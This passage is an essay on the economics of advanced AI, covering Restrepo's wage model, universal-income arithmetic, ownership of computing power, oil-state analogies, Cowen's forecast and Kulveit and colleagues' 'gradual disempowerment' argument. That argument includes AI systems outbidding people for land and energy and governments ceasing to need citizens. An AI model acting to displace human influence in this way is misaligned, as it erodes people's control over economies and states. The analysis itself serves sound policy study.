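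The claim about total wages depends most heavily on its assumptions, which are that employers pay workers exactly what they add to output and that only labour and computing power are scarce. In reality, workers in the zone without AI would need land and energy, and might have to outbid the machines' owners for them. Restrepo answers that AI would help to produce more energy and make better use of land, and that people own the land and would collect the higher rents, though this would do little for tenants. Thompson and colleagues also object that he compares full automation with no automation at all. People today already benefit from some automation, so moving from here to full automation could still make workers worse off.

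### Fifty thousand dollars each

Paying each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people 50,000 dollars a year would cost 410 trillion dollars annually. That is about 3.2 times present world output, so no tax could pay for it. If governments shared out everything the world now produces, each person would get about 15,400 dollars a year, with nothing left for building schools or replacing worn-out machines.

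These figures use market exchange rates, which understate what people in poor countries can buy. After adjusting for local prices, the IMF puts world output in 2026 at about 223 trillion dollars. The payment would still cost 1.8 times that amount.

If output reached 1,150 trillion dollars at today's prices, the same payment would take about 36 per cent of it. The remaining 740 trillion would be nearly six times present output, and would have to cover investment, public services and whatever the owners kept. The world would take about 86 years to reach that output at the 2.6 per cent growth the IMF projected for 2026, or 23 years at 10 per cent. In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as computing power when machines do only production, and faster when they also do research.

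A world that rich could afford to make everybody comfortable, so the obstacle would be distribution. Restrepo suggests either taxing the owners of computing power to pay a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns.

### Who would own the machines

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences describes leading AI research as controlled by seven large American technology companies and a handful of others. Many people own small stakes in these companies through their pensions, but people with no savings own none, and most of the world's population lives outside the countries where these companies are based.

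The gains so far are uneven between countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) says that demand for AI is helping the economies of countries that supply the technology. The Associated Press's *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. It also reports that 32 countries now produce 95 per cent of the world's growth, compared with 54 in April. Part of that change is due to the war in the Middle East rather than AI. These figures compare countries and don't show how AI income is divided between rich and poor households within them.

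A government that taxed its own machine owners might provide for its own citizens and nobody else. Suppose a tenth of the world's people lived in countries that owned all the machines. Paying those 820 million people 50,000 dollars each would cost 41 trillion dollars, or under 4 per cent of an output of 1,150 trillion. Paying everyone else the same amount would cost another 369 trillion, and those people could not vote in the countries that paid them.

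Owners could stay rich without sharing, because they wouldn't need customers who could spend only what the owners gave them. If a company gives a man 100 dollars and he spends it on the company's bread, the company has its money back but has lost the bread. It would do better to sell the bread to somebody with something to offer in return, or to use the land and energy for something its owners wanted. Owners might still share out of kindness, because they feared a revolt, or because the law made them.

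### Governments and firms that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do largely because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and customers mostly get their money by working. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a selfish ruler therefore has a reason to build schools, since an educated population produces more. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders, and people can revolt if a government treats them badly enough.

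Machines could remove these reasons one at a time. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose little money if its citizens were ill or badly educated. Automated police wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance could stop the crowd from gathering. Citizens might still vote, but the politicians they elected might rely on AI systems to write the laws and explain them.

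People could lose this comfort even if no machine rebels and nobody plans it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that lets machines decide, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. People could ask their government to protect their jobs and incomes, but the companies that profit from replacing them would have more and more money to lobby against it.

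Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In the milder one, people remain well off, perhaps on a universal income, but have little influence over the economy or the state. This outcome is close to the scenario itself and allows great comfort, but not freedom as non-domination. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs in a world that looks rich. The danger is that people in the milder outcome would be unable to prevent the worse one.

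The argument explains a good deal, but needing people can't be the only reason governments look after them. A woman of 85 pays little tax and won't fight in a war, yet in many countries she gets a pension and medical care. She can vote, however, and she has children with jobs and younger neighbours who expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, she could still vote, but she would no longer have the support of people whose work mattered.

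### Securing a share beforehand

The natural reply is that people should secure what they will need while they still have bargaining power. They could write a universal income into law, strengthen the courts and elections that would protect it, and acquire shares in the machines. A general strike is a disaster for employers when labour earns 60 per cent of national income, but they could outlast the strikers if that share fell to 7 per cent.

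A universal income and a share in the machines would protect people in different ways. A government has to fund an income every year, and a later government could reduce it. A share belongs to the person who holds it, and a government would have to confiscate it openly. But people who can sell their shares may do so when they are short of money, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the 1990s, and their children would then inherit no share. A law against selling would prevent this, but it would make the shares depend on politics again.

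Either arrangement also has to work across borders. If one country took 36 per cent of what machines earned, the owners could build their next machines in a country with lower taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose some ways to slow or avert it, but they think wealth, politics and culture influence one another so strongly that protecting any one of them separately might fail.

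Jedlička thinks they underestimate how much people would resist. In his view, their account covers how each loss of influence leads to another, but leaves out how people organise against such losses. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and workers who believe machines will make them powerless may strike, vote or riot long before it happens. He therefore expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheavals of its own.

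This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but not a reason to expect that the people who resist will win. Jedlička claims that the future could branch in more directions than Kulveit and colleagues allow, and some of those branches are worse.

### The example of oil states

States that live on oil income offer a partial test, because oil, like AI, can pay for a government without much help from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them in support. Citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

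The Gulf monarchies fit only part of the argument. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar can't vote their ruling families out, and their governments don't depend on their taxes, yet they get free schooling and health care, and often a secure government job. Oil money doesn't guarantee this comfort, however. In Equatorial Guinea, one family has ruled throughout the oil boom while much of the population has stayed poor.

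The Gulf is also a counterexample to the idea that people do well because others need them. Most residents of Kuwait and Qatar are foreigners, who do much of the work. Both economies would stop without them, but the most generous benefits go to citizens. If citizenship counts for more than usefulness, citizens of a country rich in machines might be safe even if nobody needed their work. People in countries without machines would have neither that citizenship nor work that others needed.

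Norway is the best evidence for securing votes and ownership early. It had been a democracy for generations when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969, and the state has since saved much of the income in a public fund. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show whether votes alone would protect people who did neither.

Alaska shows how a legal share can shrink. Since 1982 it has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half of the payment, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Alaskans could still vote against him, and most had other income. The cut would have been much harder on people who lived entirely on such a dividend.

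None of these places has gone as far as the scenario would, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to obey. So oil states can show what happens when a government depends less on its people, but not when it doesn't depend on them at all.

They also show how quickly income from a single source can fall. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports an IMF forecast, made during the war with Iran, that Kuwait's economy will shrink by 16.7 per cent in 2026 and Qatar's by 15.6 per cent. If world output of 1,150 trillion dollars fell by 16.7 per cent, the payment of 50,000 dollars per person would take 43 per cent of output instead of 36. The world could still afford the payment, though owners who had just lost a sixth of their income might fight harder to reduce it. A small country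 that relied on one group of data centres would be in more danger and would need savings or a share in machines elsewhere.

### Cowen's forecast of busy decades

The economist Tyler Cowen expects the leisure to arrive much later than many people in the AI industry do. In a talk at Google DeepMind in July 2026 (Cowen 2026, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*), he predicted that people will spend a long time rebuilding all their institutions around AI, including companies, charities, universities and governments. He called this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. Cowen thinks AI will take less time than the 40 or so years the United States took to distribute electricity well, but far more than a year or two, because people slow everything down.

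In the meantime, Cowen expects people to work harder. A horse trainer who learns to use AI this year gets ahead of other trainers, and one who waits five years may never catch up. Cowen, who is 64, says AI has made him much busier, and he doubts he will see the "leisure dividend" unless AI also lets him live to about 112. He thinks people will alternate between years of intense work and a long period of leisure, as they already do with retirement. In his view, Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week failed because people took much of their extra leisure at the end of their lives instead.

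Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment. He predicts that a great many people will collect and organise information that AI systems don't yet have, and that this work could become the largest part of the economy after health care. Others will run experiments or take part in them, because regulators will want to test drugs on people even when they trust a simulation. He also expects Americans, and perhaps Britons, to go abroad to help other countries adopt AI on their own terms. He thinks a Peruvian official, for example, will want to explain his country's concerns to a person, even if a machine could do the job better.

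Thompson and colleagues offer some support for a slow transition. They cite a 2024 study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper in many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the study covered only one kind of AI, and the cost of other kinds may fall differently. The evidence on jobs so far doesn't settle the matter either. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October 2026 that AI would affect around 40 per cent of jobs worldwide. Her figure combines jobs that AI improves with jobs it makes worse or eliminates, so both Cowen and a pessimist could accept it.

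Cowen's forecast is less of a challenge to Restrepo than it appears, because Cowen is describing the next few decades and Restrepo is describing where an economy ends up once machines can do everything and computing power is abundant. People may well pay extra for a human adviser, as Cowen says, but Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and doubts that many patients would insist on a human one.

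If Cowen is right about the timing, employers and governments will need people for decades more, so people will have that long to bargain for legal rights and a share in the machines. They may not use the time well, because a horse trainer who is earning more than ever and working every evening to stay ahead has little reason to worry about who will own the computers when her grandchildren grow up.
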